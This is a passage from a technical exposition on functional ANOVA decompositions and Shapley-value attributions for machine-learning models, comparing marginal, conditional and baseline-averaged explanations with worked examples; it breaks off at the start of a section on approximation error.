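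The ANOVA decomposition is the marginal decomposition for a baseline distribution with independent features. The conditional decomposition agrees with the ANOVA decomposition if the features are independent in the data and the baselines come from the data distribution. When features are dependent, the marginal and conditional decompositions generally differ, and neither has uncorrelated components. However, if f is a sum of functions of single features, dependence doesn't affect the marginal components, because each F_S is then a sum of averages over single features. The conditional components still change, as they do for f(x1, x2) = x1 when x2 is a copy of x1.

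### Generalized functional ANOVA

In 2007 Hooker proposed a decomposition that preserves part of the orthogonality when features are dependent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces its central condition to a 1994 paper by Charles Stone. Each component must be orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of its features, meaning that their product averages to zero under the data distribution. An interaction between features 1 and 2 must therefore be uncorrelated with any function of either feature alone. The two main effects may be correlated with each other, because neither {1} nor {2} contains the other.

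In the running example, suppose that the features agree three quarters of the time, so that (0, 0) and (2, 2) have probability 3/8 each, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) have probability 1/8 each. The interaction g_12 must average to zero given x1, and also given x2. Each value of either feature leaves two possible inputs, so the values of g_12 at those inputs, weighted by the inputs' probabilities, must sum to zero. Therefore g_12 must equal c/p at the two inputs where the features agree and −c/p at the other two, where p is the probability of the input and c is a constant.

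To find c, take f(2, 2) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 2) + f(0, 0), which is 8 − 0 − 4 + 0 = 4. The constant and the main effects cancel in this expression, so the interaction has to account for all of it:

c·(8/3 + 8 + 8 + 8/3) = 4

This gives c = 3/16, and the interaction at (2, 2) is (3/16)/(3/8) = 0.5. The average prediction is 3.5 and the main effects are x1 − 1 and 3·(x2 − 1), so the components at (2, 2) are 3.5, 1, 3 and 0.5. For the same distribution, the marginal components are 3.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and the conditional components are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and −1.5.

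The variance of f is now 13.75, which is the sum of the component variances, 1, 9 and 0.75, and twice the main effects' covariance of 1.5. Chastaing and colleagues define sensitivity indices that add this covariance once to the variance of each main effect and then divide by the total variance. Here the indices are 2.5/13.75, 10.5/13.75 and 0.75/13.75. Such indices always sum to one, but an index can be negative if the covariance is negative enough.

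Chastaing and colleagues proved that the decomposition exists and is unique if, for any split of the features into two groups, the joint density is never below a fixed fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. They did not have a general formula for the components, but two papers from 2026 provide one. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* covers features with finitely many values. It builds the components from functions that equal a sign divided by a probability, like the c/p above, and finds their coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. This works for any dependence between the features, but the solution is unique only if every combination of values has positive probability. Computing all the components exactly is practical for up to about 10,000 combinations.

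That condition fails when x1 = x2. Any function of both features is then a function of x1 alone at the inputs that occur, so the interaction must be zero there. The orthogonality condition allows any split of the remaining 4 between the two features, including giving all of it to one.

Ferrere and colleagues extend the construction to continuous features on a bounded box, if the density has an upper bound and a positive lower bound. They divide products of polynomials by the density of the features involved, and prove that the resulting functions form a Riesz basis. Every function with finite variance therefore has exactly one expansion in them, and a small change in the function changes the coefficients only slightly. They can then compute the decomposition by estimating the coefficients, but they leave the accuracy of these estimates to later work. In their experiments on synthetic and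 real data, main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variance of the model's output. The main effects also agreed closely overall with explanations from SHAP, a software package for Shapley attributions.

When the generalized decomposition is unique, it assigns zero to any feature that f ignores, which is an advantage over the conditional decomposition. But it still relies on rare inputs, because we can only tell two nearly identical features apart by looking at inputs where they differ. In the two-valued example, the main effect of feature 1 at x1 = 2 is [f(2, 2) + f(2, 0) − f(0, 2) − f(0, 0)]/4, however rarely (2, 0) and (0, 2) occur.

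### The dispute over inputs that never occur

Suppose again that x1 always equals x2, and compare three models: x1·x2 + x2², 2·x2² and 2·x1². They give the same predictions at (0, 0) and (2, 2), so no data from this distribution could distinguish them. At (2, 2), all three models have conditional components 4, 4, 4 and −4. Their marginal components there are 4, 0, 2, 2 for the first model, 4, 0, 4, 0 for the second, and 4, 4, 0, 0 for the third, because the marginal rule also uses their outputs at (0, 2) and (2, 0). Much of the dispute over the two rules is about whether an explanation should distinguish such models.

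Hooker (2007) objects that common diagnostics for models with dependent inputs can overemphasize regions of very low probability. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses gender and pregnancy status. If we shuffle pregnancy status among the rows, we evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters by simulating data with ten features whose true coefficients they knew. The first five features had equal coefficients, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests and small neural networks on the data, then shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much the error grew. This measure ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a larger one. When all the features were independent,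 the ranking was correct.

The cause was extrapolation. In a second simulation, the output depended only on x1, but x2 was strongly correlated with x1. Far from the data, each tree in the forest based its prediction on training points that were close in one feature or the other, so the forest's predictions changed with x2. The neural networks' predictions there varied greatly between training runs. Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance and partial dependence rather than Shapley attributions, but the marginal rule evaluates the model on the same kind of mixed input.

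They concede that linear models do not have this problem, since a straight line fitted to the data continues in the same way outside it. They also concede that the alternatives take more work, since they require training a new model or estimating how each feature depends on the others. The alternatives also give a different kind of answer. If we retrain without one of two correlated features, the other makes up for much of the loss, so each looks less important than its coefficient suggests.

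The main defence of marginal removal comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the features of a real person from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. A person's income and debts may have common causes, but the program's output depends only on the numbers it receives, and we can set those however we like. Suppose we set the inputs in S to x_S and leave the distribution of the others as it was. In Judea Pearl's notation for interventions, the expected output is

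E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_-S)]

This is the marginal rule, which is why people also call the rule interventional. The conditional expectation is different because observing a high income also gives us information about the person's debts. We can compute the right-hand side without knowing what causes what outside the program.

The original 2017 SHAP paper defined its values with conditional expectations, then approximated them with marginal ones by assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition, and that attempts to improve it by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately were a mistake. Their main example is again f(x1, x2) = x1, where x2 is a copy of x1. The Shapley value gives zero to a player who never adds anything, but in the conditional game x2 adds information about x1, so it can receive a nonzero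 attribution even though f ignores it.

Their experiments are less persuasive than this argument. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with the "true" contributions in linear models, which they took to be the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. For a linear model, that is exactly the marginal attribution, so the marginal values were bound to match it up to sampling error. The experiments could only measure how far the conditional values differ from the marginal ones.

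Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they mean causation within the program, not in the world. If an applicant's income really rose, her debts might fall too, and the formula does not account for this. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats such real-world interventions as a third removal rule, separate from the marginal and conditional ones, and argues that none of the three is right for every purpose. This third rule requires a causal model of the features, which people often do not have.

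The argument from intervention also does not resolve Hooker's objection. We can feed the program any numbers, but its outputs on impossible combinations may be accidents of training. Hiabu and colleagues, who favour the marginal decomposition, acknowledge that two models can agree wherever there is data and still have different marginal Shapley values. They cite work from 2020 in which researchers exploited this to hide a model's use of protected features.

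According to Sarpong and Commey, Kjersti Aas and her colleagues preferred conditional values to marginal ones for risk management, because marginal values can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies serious problems with both choices. The conditional rule requires a further model of how the features are related, and the marginal rule requires the model's outputs on inputs outside the distribution.

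Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on who is asking. They imagine a risk model that uses only the first of two correlated features. In a court, the features are earlier offences and race, and a convict who demands an explanation should learn that the model does not use race. In a hospital, the features are a high heart rate and obesity, and the patient may want to hear about obesity too, because losing weight could lower the heart rate. The court example is a strong case for the marginal rule. The support for the conditional rule is weaker, because the hospital advice is good only if losing weight actually lowers the heart rate, which a correlation cannot establish. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be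 more intuitive, but use correlations because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

They propose reporting both kinds of influence by splitting each conditional Shapley attribution into a direct part and a part that comes from dependence. The direct part is the change in the expected output when we set a feature to its actual value without updating the distribution of the features still unknown. The dependence part is the further change when we do update it. In the running example with x1 = x2, both features have a conditional attribution of 2 at (2, 2). For feature 1, the direct part is 0 and the dependence part is 2. For feature 2, both parts are 1. The direct parts differ from the marginal attributions, which are 1 and 3, and they do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

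## Why the average of anchored components is the marginal decomposition

Suppose we draw a baseline Z at random, compute the anchored components of a prediction, and repeat this with many fresh baselines. For every subset S, the anchored components average out to the marginal component. Write g_S(x; z) for the anchored component with baseline z, and g_S(x) for the marginal component. The averaging identity is then

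g_S(x) = E[g_S(x; Z)]

where the expectation is over the baseline distribution.

### The proof

Start from the inclusion-exclusion formula for the anchored component, with a random baseline:

g_S(x; Z) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(x_T, Z_-T), summed over all T ⊆ S

Take the expectation of both sides. The sum has 2^|S| terms, and the expectation of a finite sum is the sum of the expectations, so

E[g_S(x; Z)] = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[f(x_T, Z_-T)]

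Under the marginal rule, each expectation on the right is F_T(x) by definition:

E[g_S(x; Z)] = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F_T(x)

The right-hand side is the inclusion-exclusion formula for the marginal component, g_S(x).

The proof only requires every f(x_T, Z_-T) in the sum to have a finite expectation. The features may depend on each other in any way, f need not be smooth, and its variance may be infinite. But a finite average prediction doesn't guarantee that the other expectations exist. Let f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2, and suppose the two baseline values are always equal and follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Then f(Z) is always 0, but f(x1, Z2) = x1 − Z2 has no mean, so feature 1 has no marginal main effect. With a finite list of baselines, every expectation is a finite average, so this can't happen.

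In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x2² at (2, 2), take the baselines in the order (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2). The constants are 0, 4, 0 and 8, which average 3. The main effects of feature 1 are 0, 4, 0 and 0, which average 1. Those of feature 2 are 4, 0, 8 and 0, which average 3, and the interactions are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1. These averages are the ANOVA components. The Shapley attributions (2, 6), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (0, 0) average to (1.5, 3.5), which also matches the earlier result. We can check the identity for every x by averaging the formulas. For feature 1, E[Z2·(x1 − Z1)] = x1·E[Z2] − E[Z1·Z2] = x1 − 1, which is the ANOVA main effect.

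### Where the identity comes from

Researchers were using random baselines to explain predictions by 2010, when Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko published a method now known as IME. Mase and colleagues describe it as following the marginal rule and assuming independent features.

Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, proved a more general result. They assign weights to several candidate input distributions, each with independent features. Decomposing f under each distribution and taking the weighted average of the components gives the same components as decomposing f once under the weighted mixture of the distributions. A single baseline z is a distribution with all its probability at z. Its features are trivially independent and its ANOVA decomposition is the anchored decomposition, so the averaging identity is the theorem applied to distributions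 of this kind.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) states the identity for Shapley attributions. Each baseline defines a game in which the features are the players, and the game for a baseline distribution is the average of these games. Because the Shapley value is linear, the attribution for the distribution is the average of the single-baseline attributions. The linearity axiom covers only finite combinations of games, but the result extends to continuous distributions because the explicit formula for the Shapley value is a finite weighted sum of payoffs, so we can take expectations term by term. The identity for components implies the one for Shapley attributions, because each attribution is a fixed weighted sum of components. The reverse doesn't follow, since different components can produce the same attributions.

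In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) prove the Shapley version for a finite set of baselines with equal weights. They use this result to justify a change to DeepSHAP, a fast approximate method for neural networks, which had previously compared each input with a single average input. They also mistakenly credit Merrick and Taly with an analogous result for the conditional rule, even though Merrick and Taly explicitly exclude that rule from their result.

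### Three ways to draw baselines

The identity holds for any baseline distribution, so the way we draw the baselines determines which decomposition we get.

If we draw whole rows of a dataset as baselines, we get the marginal decomposition for that data. The removed features keep their dependence on one another, but not on the kept features. If we draw each feature separately from its own column, we also break the dependence among the removed features and get the ANOVA decomposition for independent features with the same individual distributions. If we draw each feature uniformly from its range, we get the classical ANOVA decomposition, which Sobol′ used for functions on a cube.

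Gevaert and Saeys, as well as Merrick and Taly, classify existing methods this way. KernelSHAP draws whole rows, while Quantitative Input Influence (QII, 2016) draws each feature separately. IME draws uniformly, though Merrick and Taly find the IME papers somewhat unclear on this point.

When x1 always equals x2 in the running example, drawing baselines as whole rows gives the components 4, 0, 2 and 2, and drawing each feature separately gives 3, 1, 3 and 1. These are the two sets of components from the previous section. Drawing each feature separately and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 2 gives 7/3, 1, 11/3 and 1, because the average of Z2² is then 4/3 instead of 2.

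Drawing whole rows is easily confused with drawing each feature's value separately. Mase and colleagues define "all baseline Shapley" as the average over every row of the data. Because this average uses whole rows, it does not need the features to be independent, although they say that it assumes this.

Merrick and Taly compare the methods on a model that recommends applicants to a moving company. It recommends only men who are good lifters, so f = x1·x2, where x1 is 1 for a man and x2 is 1 for a good lifter. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who are good lifters, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are neither men nor good lifters. We want to explain the recommendation of a man who is a good lifter. The table gives his Shapley attributions for each baseline, followed by the probability of that baseline under each way of drawing baselines.

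| Baseline | Attribution to male | Attribution to lifting | Whole rows | Separate draws | Uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The weighted averages for male and lifting are 0.05 and 0.45 with whole rows, 0.075 and 0.475 with separate draws, and 0.375 each with uniform draws. These match the values Merrick and Taly report for KernelSHAP, QII and IME, respectively. The three methods average the same four pairs of numbers and differ only in the weights.

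Merrick and Taly find the equal attributions most intuitive, because the model treats its two features alike, and regard the unequal ones as artifacts of the data. One could also defend the unequal ones. Nine in ten applicants are men, so being male does little to set this applicant apart, whereas being a good lifter sets him apart from half of the applicants. The equal attributions, which use a uniform distribution, compare him with an imaginary pool of applicants in which half are men.

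Uniform draws can also produce very misleading attributions. Merrick and Taly studied a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained its low prediction for a person with no capital gains. More than 90% of the people in the data had none either, but a uniform draw from the range of capital gains almost never gives exactly zero. Nearly every baseline therefore had large gains and a high predicted chance of earning more than $50,000. The attribution to capital gains was −0.79, against −0.03 with baselines drawn from the data. The −0.79 accurately describes the function, but it comes from comparing the person with people who are very rare in the data.

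### Why the conditional decomposition is not such an average

The conditional rule also fills in the removed features with random values, but unless the features are independent, the distribution of those values depends on which features we keep. In the running example with x1 = x2, if we keep nothing, the baseline is (0, 0) or (2, 2) with equal probability. If we keep x1 = 2, only (2, 2) is possible. The expectations in the proof would be over different distributions, so we could not combine them into the expectation of one anchored component.

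In this example, the conditional interaction at (2, 2) is −4. The anchored interaction is 4 for the baseline (0, 0) and 0 for the other three, so no weighted average over these baselines equals −4.

Merrick and Taly argue that no baseline distribution can reproduce every attribution the conditional rule gives. If f ignores a feature, that feature's attribution is zero for each single baseline, so the average is also zero, whatever the baseline distribution. But the conditional rule can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that f ignores, as in the earlier example with a copied feature.

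### Mixing distributions

Sometimes nobody knows which distribution is right. Borgonovo and colleagues mention a count of nineteen distributions that researchers had assigned within ten years to climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. If we combine the candidate distributions into a weighted mixture, its marginal components are the weighted averages of the candidates' components. Borgonovo and colleagues prove this for candidates with independent features, but the argument from linearity also works for dependent features.

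In the running example, the distribution in which the features agree three quarters of the time is an equal mixture of two distributions, one with independent features and one with x1 = x2. At (2, 2), the marginal components are 3, 1, 3, 1 for the first and 4, 0, 2, 2 for the second. Their averages are 3.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which are the marginal components we found directly for the mixture.

The conditional components also average correctly here, but only because each value of a single feature has the same probability under both distributions. In general, the value of a kept feature is evidence about which distribution the input came from, so the conditional rule changes the weights on the distributions, while the marginal rule keeps them fixed.

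Features that are independent under each candidate distribution are usually dependent under the mixture. For example, if two features both tend to be low under one candidate and high under another, they are correlated in the mixture. The averaged components are then correlated too, and their variances no longer add up to the variance of f. Borgonovo and colleagues show that the variance of f under the mixture is the average of its variances under the candidates, plus the variance of the mean prediction across candidates. The variance under each candidate still splits into component variances. For a standard test function with three inputs and three candidate distributions, the total variance was 11.44, of which 1.03 came from differences between the candidates' mean predictions.

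Single baselines are the extreme case. If the baselines are (0, 0) and (2, 2) with equal weight, the variance under each is zero because each is a single point. The mean predictions are 0 and 8, and their variance of 16 is the entire variance of f.

### What survives averaging

If the components satisfy a linear equation with the same coefficients for every baseline, their averages satisfy it too. For example, the components for each baseline add up to f(x), so the averaged components also add up to f(x). Minimality requires certain components to be zero for every baseline, so their averages are also zero. Any weighted sum of the averaged components, with fixed weights, equals the average of that weighted sum over baselines. This applies to the Shapley attribution and to F_S.

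Averaging also preserves monotonicity. If f is non-decreasing in a feature, so is the feature's anchored main effect at every baseline, and so is the average of those effects. Borgonovo and colleagues prove this for mixtures and note that the converse fails, since main effects can be non-decreasing even when f is not. But if a main effect both rises and falls, f is not monotonic in that feature, whichever distribution we used.

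An anchored component is zero when one of its features equals the feature's baseline value, but this rule doesn't apply to the average because the baseline value varies. In the running example, the main effect of feature 1 at x1 = 2 is zero for every baseline with z1 = 2, but its average over baselines is 1.

Chen and colleagues showed the practical effect with a network that classifies small photographs. Dark pixels received little attribution when the only baseline was an all-black image, even where they looked important, and much more when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. Chen and colleagues used DeepSHAP, which only approximates Shapley values, but they found the same bias against dark pixels in two other methods.

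The average of the absolute values is not generally the absolute value of the average, because positive and negative effects can cancel before we take the absolute value but not after. Squares have the same problem, since the average of the squares is the square of the average plus the variance. In the running example, the differences between the prediction of 8 and the baseline predictions are 8, 4, 8 and 0. Their squares average 36, but the square of their average is 25. The gap of 11 is the variance of f. Mase and colleagues make the same comparison for the squared versions of their measures. The average over all baselines and cohort Shapley both explain the difference between a prediction and the mean prediction, but their squared versions explain different totals unless all the predictions are equal.

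The ranking of the features can also change with the baseline. Feature 2 has the larger Shapley attribution with the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0), feature 1 has the larger one with (0, 2), and they tie with (2, 2). Feature 2 has the larger average attribution, which is a fair summary here, but a feature can rank first for most baselines and still have an average near zero.

### Effects that cancel

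Suppose f = x1·x2, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and we want to explain its prediction of 1 at (1, 1).

| Baseline | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Interaction | Shapley, feature 1 | Shapley, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
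| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The main effect of feature 1 is 2 for one baseline, −2 for another and 0 for the remaining two, so it averages 0.

This 0 is correct as an answer about the population, because setting feature 1 to 1 in every baseline leaves the average prediction at 0. That is useful to know when deciding whether to apply such a change to everyone. The function also has no tendency to rise or fall with feature 1 independently of feature 2, so the decomposition puts everything into the interaction.

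The averaged main effect of 0 describes the individual comparisons poorly. For half of the baselines, changing feature 1 alone moves the prediction up or down by 2, the largest change possible. A person who sees only the main effects would conclude that neither feature matters. The interaction of 1 and the Shapley attributions of 0.5 both show that the features do matter.

We can't always count on such a warning. Suppose the features can also be 0, with 1 and −1 still equally likely, and we explain the prediction at (0, 0). Every averaged component and both Shapley attributions are 0. But with the baseline (1, 1), both main effects are −1 and the interaction is 1, and with (−1, 1) all three signs are reversed. The averaged numbers at this input are the same as for a model that always returns 0. The two models' averaged components differ at inputs where x1·x2 is nonzero, but a person explaining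 one prediction normally sees only the numbers for that input.

Merrick and Taly found a similar cancellation in a real dataset. They trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. Averaged over baselines from the data, the Shapley attribution was 47 for temperature and only 3 for the hour of the day. Yet the hour had the largest attribution, by absolute value, for more than 60% of the individual baselines.

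To find out what had cancelled, they grouped the baselines by applying k-means clustering to their attribution vectors. K-means sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's average, so each group here contains baselines that lead to similar explanations.

| Average prediction in the group | Share of baselines | Hour | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 27.6% | 140 | 32 |
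| 128 | 16.5% | −57 | 107 |
| 131 | 32.5% | 31 | 38 |
| 309 | 12.9% | −86 | 14 |
| 375 | 10.5% | −247 | 58 |
| All baselines: 151 | 100% | 3 | 47 |

Nine in the evening adds 140 rentals compared with the quietest hours and subtracts 247 compared with the busiest. Averaging the groups, weighted by their shares, gives the overall average up to rounding, so grouping only shows what went into that average. Temperature, by contrast, has a positive attribution in every group, so its average is a reasonable summary.

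In another example, from the income model, a person had a low predicted income despite a high level of education, and the average attribution to education was −0.01. Education raised the prediction by 0.08 relative to one group containing 28% of the baselines, and lowered it by 0.47 relative to another containing 2.1%. More than half of the baselines were in a group with an average prediction of 0.04 and attributions close to zero. These baselines resembled the person, so comparing with them explained almost nothing, but including them pulled every average toward zero.

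The number of groups is a matter of judgement, and Merrick and Taly chose five arbitrarily. Using one group gives the ordinary average, while using as many groups as baselines means reading every explanation separately. Because the method forms the groups from attributions, someone has to work out afterward what the members of each group have in common. Merrick and Taly recommend at least looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on their mean. This requires nothing extra if one has already computed an attribution for each baseline, and it would have exposed the problem with the hour of the day.

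### Choosing what to compare with

Merrick and Taly use the identity to argue that attributions should be read as comparisons. Each single-baseline attribution explains why a prediction differs from the prediction for one other input. An average attribution therefore explains why it differs from the predictions for a group of inputs, defined by the baseline distribution. They connect this to psychology research which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one or more normal ones. If software gives a student's work a B+, for example, they think the useful comparison is with work that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the work submitted.

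On this reading, the choice of baselines is part of the question, and Merrick and Taly want the person asking to choose them deliberately. If software always uses a sample of the training data, the question is fixed in advance and may not be the one the person had in mind.

In the running example, suppose we compare the prediction of 8 at (2, 2) only with the inputs whose prediction is 0, which are (0, 0) and (2, 0). With these baselines, the components average to 0, 0, 6 and 2, and the Shapley attributions are 1 and 7. If we instead use the other two inputs, (0, 2) and (2, 2), the components average to 6, 2, 0 and 0, and the attributions are 2 and 0. Feature 2 accounts for most of the difference in the first comparison and none in the second, because x2 is 2 throughout the second group. The overall attributions, 1.5 and 3.5, are the averages of the two sets.

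Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. When the baseline was all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts had an attribution of 0.10, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had 0.00. When the baseline was accepted applicants only, whose average risk was 0.05, the attribution for recent accounts rose to 0.11, and the other three rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Some increase was inevitable because the gap to explain had grown from 0.14 to 0.23, but only 0.01 of that growth went to recent accounts. The applicant would therefore have learned about three more reasons for the refusal.

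In a medical example, Chen and colleagues explain their network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man will die within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, age and sex dominate the explanation. Compared with other older men, sex no longer matters, age matters less, and physical activity matters much more, because he is more active than most men his age. An epidemiologist would usually find the second comparison more useful.

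They also tested the two sets of attributions by replacing features in order of attribution and recording how the prediction changed. The attributions relative to older men did substantially better. But they replaced each feature with its average among older men, which favours those attributions. The test supports their claim that these attributions answer a question about older men, but it gives no reason to prefer that question.

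Chen and colleagues also choose groups with k-means, but they cluster people by features such as age and sex rather than by attributions, so a person can name the groups before seeing any explanation. Like Sundararajan and Najmi, they recommend matching on features that people can't change. They add that mixing the features of two similar people may produce fewer unrealistic inputs. However, positive and negative effects can still cancel within such a group, and Merrick and Taly's clusters are better at preventing this. An analyst can combine the two methods by choosing a comparison group and then clustering the attributions within it.

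Matching the group to the applicant can largely hide a penalty for age, as can using a single baseline with the applicant's own age.

Even with a well-chosen group, comparing a person with others does not show what would happen if that person changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor who sees that age has a marginal Shapley attribution of −0.22 for a patient of 43 and about zero for a patient of 53. The doctor cannot infer from this that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, because a change in age can also change the attributions to other features. Günther and colleagues show a patient for whom the model's prediction falls with age, even though the attribution to age rises with age among similar patients.

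In the running example, changing x1 from 2 to 0 while x2 stays at 2 lowers the prediction by 4, from 8 to 4, but lowers the averaged attribution to feature 1 by only 3, from 1.5 to −1.5. The attribution to feature 2 falls by the remaining 1, from 3.5 to 2.5, although x2 has not changed. Günther and colleagues propose that providers plot, next to each feature's attribution, how much the predictions for similar patients change when only that feature varies. If the range is wide, the doctor should not use the attributions to predict the effect of a change.

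## Using one well-chosen baseline in place of the average

Averaging over many baselines takes many model outputs, so a single baseline whose components equal the averaged ones would save computation. In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x2² at (2, 2) with each feature independently 0 or 2, the averaged components are 3, 1, 3 and 1. None of the four possible inputs gives these values as the baseline, but a baseline doesn't have to be a possible input.

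### The mean input

An obvious candidate is the mean input, in which every feature has its average value. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the anchored decomposition at this baseline exactly equals the marginal decomposition for linear models, whether or not the features are independent, and for multilinear models with independent features. A multilinear model is a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of different features, so it can contain x1·x2 but not x2².

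The proof compares the outputs F_S, which determine the components. The marginal rule averages the model's output over the removed features. The average of w·X_j is w times the average of X_j, and the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages. So in both cases the average output equals the output when the removed features are set to their averages.

In the running example, using the mean input (1, 1) as the baseline gives the components 2, 1, 4 and 1. The constant is too low by 1 and the main effect of feature 2 is too high by 1. The squared term causes both errors. When feature 2 is removed, the marginal rule replaces x2² with its average, which is 2, but the mean input replaces it with the square of the average, which is 1. The difference, which is the variance of feature 2, lowers F_∅ and F_1 equally, so it cancels in the main effect of feature 1 and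 in the interaction. The Shapley attribution of feature 2 becomes 4.5 instead of 3.5.

This error depends on what the model does at inputs that never occur. Since x2² and 2·x2 are equal at 0 and at 2, the function x1·x2 + 2·x2 has the same four outputs as f and therefore the same ANOVA components. But this function is multilinear, so the mean input gives those components correctly, as 3, 1, 3 and 1. Similarly, two models with a yes-or-no feature can agree on every real input and still get different explanations from the mean input, because they differ at a value between yes and no.

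Dependence between the features causes another error. Fumagalli and colleagues work out the components of a model that contains the product of two correlated features. If the product has coefficient w, the correlation adds w times the covariance to the constant and to the interaction, and subtracts it from each main effect. For example, if x1 always equals x2 in the function x1·x2 + 2·x2, the covariance is 1, so the marginal components at (2, 2) are 4 for the constant, 0 for x1, 2 for x2 and 2 for the interaction. The mean input still gives 3, 1, 3 and 1, because it depends only on each feature's mean.

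Chen and colleagues say that a single average baseline is incorrect for non-linear models. This is right as a general warning, although multilinear models with independent features are an exception.

### A baseline with an average output

In 2003 Sobol′ suggested choosing the baseline by its output instead. *On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point* (Gao and Hesthaven, 2010) describes the method. We compute f at a moderate number of points spread evenly over the input space and use the results to estimate the mean output. The baseline is the point whose output is closest to that mean.

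The reason for this choice is that it gives the best constant. If we use f(z) to predict f(X) for a random input X, the mean squared error is

Var f(X) + (f(z) − E[f(X)])²

which is smallest when f(z) equals the mean output. In the running example, the variance is 11 and the mean is 3, so the errors for the baselines (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) are 20, 12, 20 and 36. The best of these is (0, 2), with an output of 4. But this baseline attributes nothing to feature 2.

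We can match the mean output exactly if we allow baseline values between 0 and 2. The baseline (2, 1) has an output of 2 + 1 = 3. The other components are then 0, 5 and 0 instead of 1, 3 and 1, because feature 1 is at its baseline value and the whole change in output comes from feature 2. The baseline (0, √3) also has an output of exactly 3, but it gives feature 1 a main effect of about 3.46. As Gao and Hesthaven point out, the rule guarantees nothing about components beyond the constant.

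No other single baseline would do better on all four components. The main effect of feature 1 is z2·(2 − z1) and the interaction is (2 − z1)·(2 − z2). Both must equal 1, so z2 = 2 − z2, which gives z2 = 1 and then z1 = 1. This baseline is the mean input, whose constant is 2 rather than 3.

Matching only the Shapley attributions is easier. The baseline (1.08, 1.27) gives very nearly the correct values of 1.5 and 3.5 at (2, 2). But we could only find this baseline because we already knew those values, and it doesn't work for other inputs. At (0, 2) it gives feature 1 an attribution of −1.77 instead of the correct −1.5.

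Some models have no input whose output equals the average. Suppose a model returns 1 for applicants who earn more than $100,000 and 0 for everyone else, and one applicant in ten earns more than $100,000. The average output is 0.1, and the marginal main effect of income for a high earner is 0.9. With a single baseline, that main effect is 0 if the baseline applicant is also a high earner, because the constant is then 1. Otherwise the constant is 0 and the main effect is 1. Decision trees have outputs of this kind because they split features at thresholds.

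### Dropping the high-order components

Much of the research on choosing a baseline aims instead to approximate a function that is slow to evaluate by the sum of its low-order components. A function of 100 features has 2^100 components, but only 5,051 of them have order 2 or less. If the rest are small, the sum of those 5,051 approximates the function well. For any baseline, the components sum to f exactly, so the only error comes from the ones we drop.

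If the features are independent, the sum of the ANOVA components up to a given order has the smallest mean squared error of any approximation built from terms up to that order. Rahman (2013) proves this in *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions*, using the fact that the components are uncorrelated. The ANOVA sum leaves out only higher-order components, which are uncorrelated with every function built from terms up to the chosen order. The mean squared error of any other such approximation is therefore the error of the ANOVA sum plus the mean squared distance between the two approximations.

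How much worse is an anchored approximation? Wang (2008), in *On the approximation error in high dimensional model representation*, answered this for a baseline drawn at random. Let V_l be the share of the variance of f that belongs to ANOVA components of order l. If we keep the constant and the main effects, the ANOVA error as a share of the variance is V_2 + V_3 + … + V_d. The anchored error, averaged over baselines, is

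Σ (l² − l + 2)·V_l, summed over l from 2 to d

The factor is 4 for pairs of features, 8 for triples and 14 for groups of four, so the expected error is at least four times the ANOVA error. Wang assumed that features and baselines are uniform on [0, 1]. Rahman extended the theorem to any independent features, provided that the baseline comes from the same distribution as the inputs.

### Where the factor comes from

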